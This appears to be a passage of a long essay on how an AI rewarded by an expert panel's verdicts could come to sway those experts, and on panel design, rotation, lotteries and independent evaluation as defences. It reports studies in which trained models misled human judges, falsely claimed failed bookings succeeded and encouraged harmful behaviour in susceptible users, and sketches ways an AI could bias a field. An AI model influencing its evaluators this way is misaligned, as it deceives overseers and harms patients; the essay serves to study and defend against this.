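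The AI has an instrumental control incentive on something in the diagram if it could use that thing to change its score. More exactly, it has the incentive if its expected score could change when its action affects only that thing, such as a clinician's mood, and everything else stays as the AI's best policy would have left it. A diagram provably allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows lead from the decision to the thing and on to the score.

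For the treatment programme, a designer might draw these paths:

- treatment → patient's health → clinicians' impression → verdict → score
- case file → clinicians' impression → verdict → score
- teaching cases → clinicians' standard of recovery → verdict → score

All of these paths pass through the verdict, so the test finds an incentive to control the verdict even for an AI that only treats patients well. A designer who drew the experts' judgment as a single node would therefore learn very little. The paths to look for are those that reach the verdict without going through the patient's health. Some of these are useful, since an accurate file helps clinicians see that a patient has recovered, but the diagram cannot distinguish an accurate file from a flattering one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that it is often unclear which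 nodes and arrows a training set-up calls for, and that a person's beliefs cannot be cleanly separated from their preferences.

If the goal is recovery itself, as under evidential deference, there is no arrow from the verdict to the score. A path that bypasses the patient's health therefore no longer reaches the score.

A designer can also use the method to decide what to check before giving the AI a new task. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has value of control if the AI would gain from setting it, even if it has no way to do so. The standard of recovery that clinicians learned in medical school has value of control because a laxer standard would raise the score, but an AI that arrived later could not have affected it. If the hospital then asks the AI to write teaching material for students, it adds the missing arrow from the AI's actions to the standard that the next generation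 of clinicians learns.

As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. An AI with k = 1 and one with k = 40 have the same diagram, although the first would spend a sixteenth of a unit on the panel and the second would spend everything it has. The test also misses side effects that the AI has no incentive to cause, such as a schedule that exhausts the clinicians without changing how they vote.

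### Having an incentive and acting on it

Carroll and colleagues list several reasons an AI may not act on an incentive. It may have had too little data or training, it may lack the capacity, or it may have learned a strategy that works fairly well and never found a better one. They reserve the word "intent" for a system that we can understand as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, and they add that they are not making a claim about the system's mind or moral status.

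An AI could therefore come to influence the panel in two ways. It might plan to, by predicting what kind of file each clinician will approve and writing files to match. Or training might produce the same files without any plan. If the developer adjusts the AI after each batch to make whatever preceded a yes vote more likely, and confidently worded files get more yes votes, the AI will write more confidently, even if it has no representation of the clinicians.

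Carroll and colleagues discuss the idea that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. This suggests one way to distinguish planning from a trained habit. A designer could tell the AI that a new panel distrusts confident wording. An AI that was planning around the clinicians should tone down its files straight away, while a trained habit would probably persist until the new panel's votes had retrained the AI. The result would not be conclusive, since a planning AI might doubt what it was told.

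The difference affects which safeguards work. Announcing a penalty in advance might deter an AI that plans to influence the experts, but it won't change a habit of influencing them unless the penalty is also applied in training. If the influence comes from habit, someone who reads the AI's reasoning for signs of a plan could find none, even as the panel grows more lenient.

An AI can also influence the experts without having an incentive to. Language models learn from human writing, some of which is manipulative, and may imitate that manipulation whether or not doing so serves their goals.

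### Experiments on trained models

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether models learn to influence their judges when training rewards them for winning approval. Both used models that are small and weak by today's standards.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict such ratings, and then train the first model to score well on the predictions. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a general reward model, built from users' preferences between chatbots, and another with a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments.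 In the other task, the model wrote short programs, and they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes and the passage for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes each and the means to run them. The judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Correctness barely changed with training, but the judges' opinions did:

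| Task | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Between 71 and 90 percent of the judges, depending on the task, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible judges do not explain the increase. The judges were still trying, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the judges' tests.

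For two years this was among the best evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged it after reading the code, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the model being trained saw them. Using another model's judgment, they estimated that about 87 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it had no way to recognise a right answer.

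In the full account on ICLR Blogposts, they describe repairing the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, which required a newer model that could read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near chance in the original. They think this reverses the original finding. But when they cut the passage again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges.

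*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that many developers have to shorten texts in training, and that a reward model without the passage represents people who have no time to check a long article. The second point has some force, because the human judges in the study did have the passage and the trained model still misled them. But the critique does raise doubt about how often normal training would produce such a model.

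The dispute fits the effort model fairly well. When the AI cannot do the task, r is close to zero, and when the judge cannot check the answer, k is high, so nearly all the gains come from persuasion. With the passage restored, honest work is rewarded and the AI gets better at it. A hospital that asked its AI to cure incurable patients and gave clinicians five minutes per file would resemble the original experiment more than the repaired one.

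Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users instead of hired judges. They had one language model play the users and rate another's replies, then repeatedly trained the second model on the ratings. In one of the four kinds of conversation they built, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. When every user rewarded harmful replies, a model that had started out well-behaved learned within a few rounds to encourage the drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

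In a more realistic mix for the therapy conversations, only 2 percent of users would reward such replies. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. In most of these runs the descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model targeted these users even when the descriptions implied neither. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained on this mix scored no worse than before training.

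The attempted repairs only partly worked. When ordinary safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, the harmful advice hardly declined, but the model did better on the standard tests. In the case of the failing booking tool, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of travelling instead, with remarks about the weather at their destination. An auditor of false recoveries could likewise remove the crude ones while leaving the AI a reason to find others.

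When the model was asked to write out its reasoning first, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues had not trained it on written reasoning, so they suspect it was rationalising what training had already rewarded. Some passages read like deliberate manipulation, but the researchers point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the model was planning to manipulate users.

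The users in this experiment were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues say that some of the ratings were unrealistic. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen's study, but they accept that training on user feedback has led deployed products to mislead people. A panel of nine known clinicians may be more like the simulated users than like Wen's judges, because a hospital's AI would see the same nine people vote for months, whereas a model in training usually has no information about which hired judge will rate it. But the therapy experiment's tens of thousands of starting situations could yield far more ratings than nine clinicians could, so an AI that learned only from the clinicians' votes would learn slowly.

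### How far the lobbyist comparison holds

Hardly anyone has observed an AI capturing a panel of experts, but some of the theory of how lobbyists capture regulators seems to carry over. Stigler's imbalance of stakes reappears because the AI's entire score depends on the verdicts, while each patient cares mainly about one. Wagner's account of agencies buried in technical material also applies, perhaps more strongly, because an AI can produce a thousand pages with almost no effort.

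The AI is harder to contain than a lobbyist. It writes the files the panel relies on, whereas a lobbyist argues from outside. Firms often have rivals with money to expose them, as lorry companies had reason to oppose the railways, but the AI has no rival unless the designer provides one. A lobbyist can also lose a licence, a reputation or their liberty, while an AI responds to punishment only if it affects its score or training. If many hospitals use the same model, a technique it learns from one panel could reach all the others with the next update.

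Other parts of the theory do not apply well to an AI. An AI that controls no jobs can't credibly promise an expert a well-paid one. Kwak's bank regulators adopted the views of people they saw as similar to themselves or higher in status, and it is uncertain whether clinicians would see software that way. The largest difference helps the designer. A firm wants profits whatever the regulator does, but an AI has a stake in the verdict only because someone built it into the goal or the training, and that person can change it.

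### Removing the incentive

A designer can try to remove the incentive itself instead of guarding the clinicians against it, but each way of doing so has drawbacks. One is to score the AI only by judgments that the panel made before it started. This ties the AI to old opinions, and it would still gain by persuading today's clinicians to prescribe whatever those opinions favour. Another is to score it by what the panel would have decided without it. Everitt and colleagues suggest something similar for a system that recommends posts. They would train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the system for the clicks that model predicts. A hospital could train such a model on verdicts from wards where the AI had never worked. But nobody can observe what the panel would have decided, so an AI could learn to exploit the model's errors, and it would get no credit for teaching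 the clinicians something true. A third way is to leave the panel's judgment in place and have the AI ignore any gain that comes through changing it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates this with a person who blocks a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. The redesigned agent calculates its score as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hiding an incentive, because the causal path still exists. The main drawback is that an AI that ignores its effect on the clinicians also has no reason to avoid swaying them by accident. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight objectives, including versions of these, and found that every one either allowed unwanted influence or was so cautious that in many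 cases the AI could do nothing.

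## Choosing, paying and rotating the members

None of these designs fully removes the AI's incentive to influence the clinicians, so the designer also has to protect the panel, starting with who sits on it. Excluding people who take bribes or have money at stake helps, but even an entirely honest panel can come to favour an interested party if the people who get onto it tend to hold views that already suit that party.

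### How an honest field becomes biased

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks followed an irregular heartbeat, so many cardiologists expected drugs that steadied the heartbeat to prevent attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make the irregularity worse. His group tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Other researchers, such as Joel Morganroth, only checked whether the heartbeat had steadied, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

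The manufacturers funded researchers like Morganroth and arranged for him to chair a conference they organised on how the American drug regulator should evaluate these drugs. Researchers who disagreed attended but did not get to present. The favoured group was well funded and published a great deal, and its members went on to write textbooks and sit on the regulator's advisory panels. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

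Morganroth had recommended the same methods before the industry paid him. The companies could give resources to people whose honest methods happened to suit them, and the profession promoted whoever was productive, so the companies did not have to change anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. The companies also withdrew support when a researcher's work stopped suiting them. Roger Winkle, another early enthusiast, lost his industry contracts after he identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously.

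The money may have swayed these researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which that cannot happen. In each round, twenty researchers choose between two treatments, run trials of whichever they think works better, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule on their own results and their colleagues'. Treatment A's true success rate is 50 percent, and treatment B's is 45 percent. But the researchers measure success in different ways, so each method has its own success rates, scattered around the true ones, and some methods make B look better. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, and is more likely to copy someone who runs many trials.

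The company sells B and funds extra trials by any researcher whose method overestimates B's success rate by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. This funding made the community less likely to settle on A, even though the researchers ignored who funded them, and larger grants strengthened the effect. The effect depended on researchers using different methods, because the company had no basis for selecting among researchers who all measured success in the same way.

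As a smaller example, suppose ten researchers each run 75 trials a year, and two of them use methods that favour the company's drug. Those two run a fifth of the trials, so a fifth of newcomers copy them. If the company pays for 100 more trials by each, they run 350 of the field's 950 trials, and 37 percent of newcomers copy them. Now suppose a public agency, hoping to balance the company's influence, pays for another 100 trials by each researcher who already runs more than 100. Only the same two qualify, and their share rises to 48 percent.

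Holman and Bruner found this in their simulations too. Independent funding made the community less reliable when the agency rewarded total productivity, but it helped considerably when the agency decided who qualified without counting company-funded trials.

The simulation shows that industrial selection can happen, but not how common it is. Even without a company, many of the simulated communities chose the worse treatment once their methods varied enough. In the real case, the researchers had conflicts of interest, so nobody can be sure that selection was the only cause.

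An AI could produce the same effect by giving out help instead of money. Suppose some clinicians judge recovery by a symptom questionnaire and others by watching the patient climb a flight of stairs, and more patients pass the questionnaire. If the AI supplies the first group with data, analyses and draft papers, they will publish more, and a hospital that recruits its panel from the most-published clinicians will fill it with people who use the questionnaire. The AI could do this without planning to, if it helped everyone who asked but was more useful to people whose research relied on records it already held. This is an inference from the heart drug case, since nobody has reported an AI changing a field in this way.

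Asking candidates about their finances would not reveal the problem. The hospital could instead reserve seats for clinicians who use different methods, or compare candidates only on work they did without the AI's help. The second option follows the policy that worked in the simulation, but someone would have to keep a record of whom the AI had helped.

### The panels that define mental disorders

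The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) already works almost like a deference clause. The American Psychiatric Association publishes it, and panels of specialists write the criteria for each disorder. American clinicians and insurers rely on those criteria, so a change in wording can determine whether a grieving widow counts as ill. Until 2013, its criteria discouraged clinicians from diagnosing major depression in most people during the first two months after a loved one's death. The fifth edition removed that exception, so more people could be diagnosed and prescribed drugs for depression.

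Many of the people who write the criteria have ties to drug companies. In *Financial Ties between DSM-IV Panel Members and the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2006), Cosgrove, Krimsky and colleagues found that 95 of the 170 panel members (56 percent) had at least one financial tie. On the panels for mood disorders and for schizophrenia, where drugs are a standard treatment, every member did.

For the fifth edition of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association required members to disclose their interests and capped most of their industry income at $10,000 a year while they served. Cosgrove and Krimsky reported in 2012 that 69 percent of the task force in charge had industry ties, up from 57 percent for the previous edition. In *Undisclosed Financial Conflicts of Interest in DSM-5-TR*, Davis and colleagues (2024) searched a federal payments database for the people who had revised the fifth edition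 and found that 55 of the 92 American physicians among them had received a total of about $14.2 million from industry between 2016 and 2019.

These figures don't show that money changed any criterion. Psychiatrists who wanted to remove the exception for grief argued that depression after a death resembles depression after a divorce or the loss of a job, which the manual had never excluded. They may have been right. Companies may also have hired them because they already held this view. Disclosure would then reveal the payments but not how the panel came to lean one way. If companies tend to fund the leading researchers in a field, the association could not easily have excluded everyone with ties to industry. A designer who needs nine specialists in a disease with an expensive treatment may also struggle to find enough without such ties.

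### Who appoints and who pays

Selection matters even more when the interested party chooses the judges. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Audits often sold for less than it cost to measure the pollution, which suggested that some auditors never measured it.

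Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. They left about half under the usual system. For the others, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
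- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, against an average of about 24,000 under the usual system, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also took readings at factories under the usual system and found that its audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for nearly three-quarters of the factories, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings.

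The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest sites. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

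Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. A flat fee would do little if a factory could secretly pay the auditor more and nobody checked the readings, and checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find their next client. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported soot and dust readings just under the limit at 39 percent of factories, while the engineers found such readings at only 14 percent.

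In the treatment programme, the hospital may have a similar interest to the factories. If its income depends on the number of patients who recover, and it picks and pays the clinicians, the panel may become lenient even if the AI does nothing. An outside body could assign clinicians at random and pay them a flat fee for each case, however they vote. The AI should have no part in assigning them, approving their fees or deciding whose contract to renew, since any of those tasks would put it in the factories' position.

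The repeat visits are harder to copy, because two honest clinicians may disagree about whether a tired patient has recovered, while an engineer can measure the same chimney again with the same instrument. If the hospital paid clinicians for agreeing with a second examiner, it would reward them for guessing that examiner's opinion. Random re-examination would still help in clear cases, such as when the panel has declared a patient well who cannot get out of bed.

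### The evaluators inside AI companies

The AI industry is now disputing who should appoint and pay examiners. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked outside organisations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Here the interested party is the company, which may want a favourable report to show customers, investors or regulators. The AI's goal does not refer to the evaluators' opinion, so this is evidence of how companies treat examiners rather than how an AI would treat a panel.

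Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator whose staff would test models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though it said the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

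Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. The two companies had already set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. An evaluator in that position could lose a valuable partner by publishing a harsh report, even if its fee did not depend on the findings. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, to be independent, evaluators should not be owned by the leading AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture appears to fail the second condition. But ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the evaluator partnership is not exclusive. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, a research non-profit that would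 use its own funds.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, describe the planned work. Apollo Research would send a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. Transluce would spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire would study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but would also publish findings.

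Critics mostly objected to the control OpenAI kept. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team and choose which of its staff they speak to. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out in an NPR report on WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

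OpenAI can also affect what the evaluators publish. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This last term is valuable because it lets readers see that something is missing.

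OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can request statements about things they learn informally. The company does have secrets to protect, but the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat from that promise, and Mowshowitz agreed, although he thought the four organisations were good choices.

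Neither company has adopted the central feature of the Gujarat reform, an outside body that assigns the examiner. Funding arrangements vary more. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which removes one source of pressure, though critics including the former White House adviser David Sacks have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in its evaluation. Both measures address financial pressure, but a company can also put pressure on an evaluator by limiting its access. When METR (2026) published an assessment of an OpenAI model in June, it disclosed that the company's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR worked without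 pay on a later assessment of a Claude model, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary but METR approved the final version.

Industrial selection could happen here even if every evaluator stayed honest. Evaluators use different methods, and the evaluators a company admits will see unreleased models, publish more and train more of the field. If companies kept admitting evaluators whose methods tended to find few problems, those methods would gradually become standard. Nothing so far shows that OpenAI chose its evaluators this way. Its choice of METR counts against it, since METR had helped investigate OpenAI's most embarrassing incident of the year.

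### Rotation

An interested party can get to know the members over time, however carefully they were chosen. Rotation, which replaces members on a schedule or by lot, is meant to prevent that. It should work best against bribery, because bribery depends on trust. A firm cannot sue an official who takes its money and does nothing, but it can withhold future payments if the two expect to deal with each other again.

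In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy*, Abbink (2004) tested rotation in the laboratory. One participant played a firm and could offer money to another, who played an official. An official who took the money could then grant or refuse the firm a favour that harmed other participants. In some sessions the same two people played together throughout, while in others the pairs changed every round. When the pairs changed, firms offered smaller bribes and officials granted the harmful favour less often.

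An AI may not need bargains, since a well-written file can sway a clinician who expects nothing in return. Rotation should still help if influence lasts. In the earlier four-round example, with a persuasiveness of 10, the AI spent all 100 units of its first round on the panel. Now suppose the designer replaces the entire panel every L rounds with people who hold the original standard. Each unit of influence then benefits the AI L times, and the AI does best by spending (10L/4)² units on each new panel.

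| Length of term | Effort on panels, all four rounds | Real recoveries | False recoveries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds | 100 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Two rounds | 50 | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| One round | 25 | 750 | 100 | 850 |

Halving the term halves both the effort that the AI puts into influence and the number of false recoveries. But the calculation assumes that new members judge as well as old ones and that the AI starts from nothing with each panel. An AI that has learned what persuades clinicians in general will keep that advantage when the members change.

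Evidence from company accounts gives some reason to doubt that. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found that accounts were of lower quality when a company had kept the same audit firm for two or three years than when it had kept it for four to eight, with no decline after that. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years. A new auditor does not yet know where a company might hide things. However, most of these companies had changed auditors by choice, so the studies cannot show what would happen if everyone had to rotate. A company in trouble may also be more likely to change auditors, which could explain part of the pattern.

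Rotation also does little if the interested party chooses the replacement. Under Gujarat's old system, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors still falsified their reports, because the factory would also choose the next auditor and a reputation for leniency attracted clients.

In the United States, a federal agency and a state agency take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed timetable. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners were nearly twice as likely to lower a bank's rating, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient in order to win jobs in banking. The states' greater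 concern for the local economy, along with some differences in resources, seemed to explain more of the leniency.

Alternation therefore revealed a bias that a single examiner would have hidden, but it did not remove that bias. A hospital could alternate two panels and check whether approvals jump when the panels switch. The hospital would have to keep the AI from choosing when cases are reviewed. Otherwise the AI could send doubtful patients to the lenient panel and healthy ones to the strict panel, which would raise its score and make the two approval rates look more alike.

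The hospital could replace only three of the nine clinicians each year, so that six always have experience. But newcomers would learn from their colleagues how the panel applies its standard. If the AI has already made those colleagues lenient, they may pass the leniency on without further effort by the AI.

### Drawing members by lot

Even if the AI knows from a schedule when members will change, drawing them by lot keeps it from knowing who will come next. But it doesn't need to know if a large enough share of the pool already leans its way. Suppose the hospital draws nine clinicians from a large pool in which a fraction p is captured, meaning they will vote as the AI would like. The chance that captured members hold at least five of the nine seats is the sum, from k = 5 to 9, of C(9, k)pᵏ(1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine.

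| Share of the pool captured | Chance of a captured majority, one draw | Chance of at least one in 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 33% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 88% |
| 40% | 26.7% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 50% | Almost certain |

Choosing panel members by lot protects well against an AI that cultivates individuals. To control a fixed panel of nine, the AI has to win over five people. If the hospital instead draws a new panel of nine for each case from a pool of 300, the AI would need to win over about 150 people for an even chance of a majority. But the protection weakens quickly as the captured share of the pool grows. If industrial selection raised the share of lenient clinicians from a fifth to two-fifths, the chance of a lenient majority would rise from 2.0 to 26.7 percent, even though nobody had tampered with the draw.

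The last column matters when one bad verdict can't be undone. With a fifth of the pool captured, a hospital that drew one panel and kept it for 20 cases would have a 2.0 percent chance of a captured majority, which would then decide all 20. If it drew a new panel for each case, the chance of a captured majority deciding at least one would be about 33 percent. Either way, captured majorities would decide about 0.4 of the 20 cases on average. New draws are probably better for patients, because a patient wrongly declared well can usually come back for treatment, so one bad panel does limited harm. But if an AI wants to certify a chemical plant as safe to start, a single wrong verdict might cause an explosion, so drawing a new panel each time makes a disaster more likely.

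For decisions like that, the designer could require two separately drawn panels to agree. With a fifth of the pool captured, the chance that both panels have captured majorities is about 0.04 percent for one decision, and 0.8 percent for at least one decision in 20. With two-fifths captured, the chance over 20 decisions is still 77 percent. Larger panels help only if most of the pool is sound, because a larger sample resembles the pool more closely. If the hospital drew 25 clinicians instead of nine, a captured majority would become very unlikely with 20 percent of the pool captured, but with 60 percent captured its chance would rise from 73 to 85 percent.

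The people who accept the invitation may also differ from the list as a whole. Suppose a fifth of the clinicians on the list are lenient, but the strict ones are only half as likely to accept, perhaps because they know the AI's files will take them longer to check. A third of those who accept will then be lenient, and the chance of a lenient majority rises from 2.0 to 14.5 percent. An AI could cause this by making the work tedious for careful people, without knowing any of their names. The hospital can reduce the effect by paying for the time careful checking takes, and by making service compulsory and excusing people only for good reasons, as courts do with juries.

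It could also choose members separately from groups of clinicians who use different methods, such as three who rely on questionnaires, three who examine patients physically and three who follow them up for a year. Then supporters of a single method could not hold a majority of the seats, however much the AI had helped them. But someone has to decide which methods deserve seats, and clinicians who use a poor method would get three votes like the others. And if all three groups learned what recovery means from material that the AI wrote, dividing the seats would offer little protection.

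## Protecting how the experts are trained

Clinicians decide what counts as recovery long before a hospital asks them to sit on a panel. If the AI that runs the treatment programme supplies the cases they study or the papers they read, it can change their standard, and the panel will then apply the changed standard however the hospital selects its members. The AI can do this without teaching anything false. An American course for judges suggests how much honest teaching can influence people who already hold office.

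### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began offering federal judges a two-week course in economics at a beachside hotel. The organisers covered the judges' expenses and invited their families, and much of the money came from pro-business foundations and corporations. The lecturers included conservative economists such as Milton Friedman and liberal ones such as Paul Samuelson. They taught subjects like supply and demand, property rights and basic statistics. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

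*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) estimates how the course changed the judges' decisions. Judges who choose to study economics probably differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared only judges who attended at some point. They measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to colleagues on the same court in the same year who had attended earlier or would attend later. When a judge attended was partly luck, because the organisers admitted judges in order of application and had more applicants than places from 1977 until the late 1980s, so late applicants had to wait for another session. Courts also generally assign cases at random, so the trained judges did not simply receive different cases.

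The researchers measured how similar the wording of appeal judges' opinions was to a list of economic terms such as "externality" and "deterrence". They assessed rulings by counting votes against federal labour and environmental agencies, which economists of Manne's school had often criticised. They studied sentencing using about a million criminal cases from the trial courts.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main doubt |
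|---|---|---|
| Economic language in opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.5 before 1987 | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | May have started before the course |
| Prison sentences, all crimes | Up 6 points | Earlier trends possible |
| Prison sentences, non-drug crimes | Up 8 points | Earlier trends possible |
| Prison sentences, drug crimes | Up 4 points | Not statistically significant |
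| Antitrust rulings | No clear change | Only about 100 cases |

The increase in votes against the agencies is large, but in some versions of the analysis the judges had begun to move that way before they attended. Judges who were already turning against regulation may have signed up for that reason. The earlier trend disappears when Ash and colleagues account for how many of a judge's peers had attended, but they concede that they cannot fully rule out that kind of self-selection. The results for language and for votes against the agencies also do not hold when the analysis gives more weight to busier courts and years. Manne's organisation also kept sending judges reading material and inviting them to events, so the two-week programme may not explain the whole effect.

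The evidence of an effect is weakest in antitrust. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) listed laxer antitrust enforcement among the findings in an early version of the study, but the abstract of the version published in 2026 leaves it out. This makes it harder to argue that the donors bought rulings, because when Manne asked eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, in letters that focused on antitrust law, all eleven paid.

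### Why this is hard to call corruption

The course is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment on how sincere teaching can shape an authority. The judges' verdicts settled what the law was, since the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1 percent of federal appeal decisions. People with a stake in those verdicts paid for the course, but the teachers seem to have believed what they taught. When each judge attended was partly accidental because there was a queue.

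Nobody had to accept a bribe or abandon an honest opinion. The organisers did not pick which judges came, and they taught only mainstream economics. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later one of the Supreme Court's best-known liberals, thanked them warmly. Other researchers found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with this training, so it may have improved some decisions. The weaker effect on sentences for drug crimes also fits what Friedman taught, since he argued for legalising drugs. Corporate donors had no obvious reason to want drugs legalised.

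The teaching was not balanced, though. George Priest, who taught on the course, wrote that Manne gave the liberal economists safe subjects, such as supply and demand.

Ash and colleagues suggest that the rigour of economics made the course more persuasive. Experienced judges would have seen through crude advocacy, but they could trust an economist who had to report whatever the analysis showed. A sponsor can still benefit from honest economists by choosing which analyses the judges hear about. An AI that supplied teaching cases could be similarly selective. It might accurately describe many patients who felt unwell at discharge and went on to thrive, but few who looked well and relapsed.

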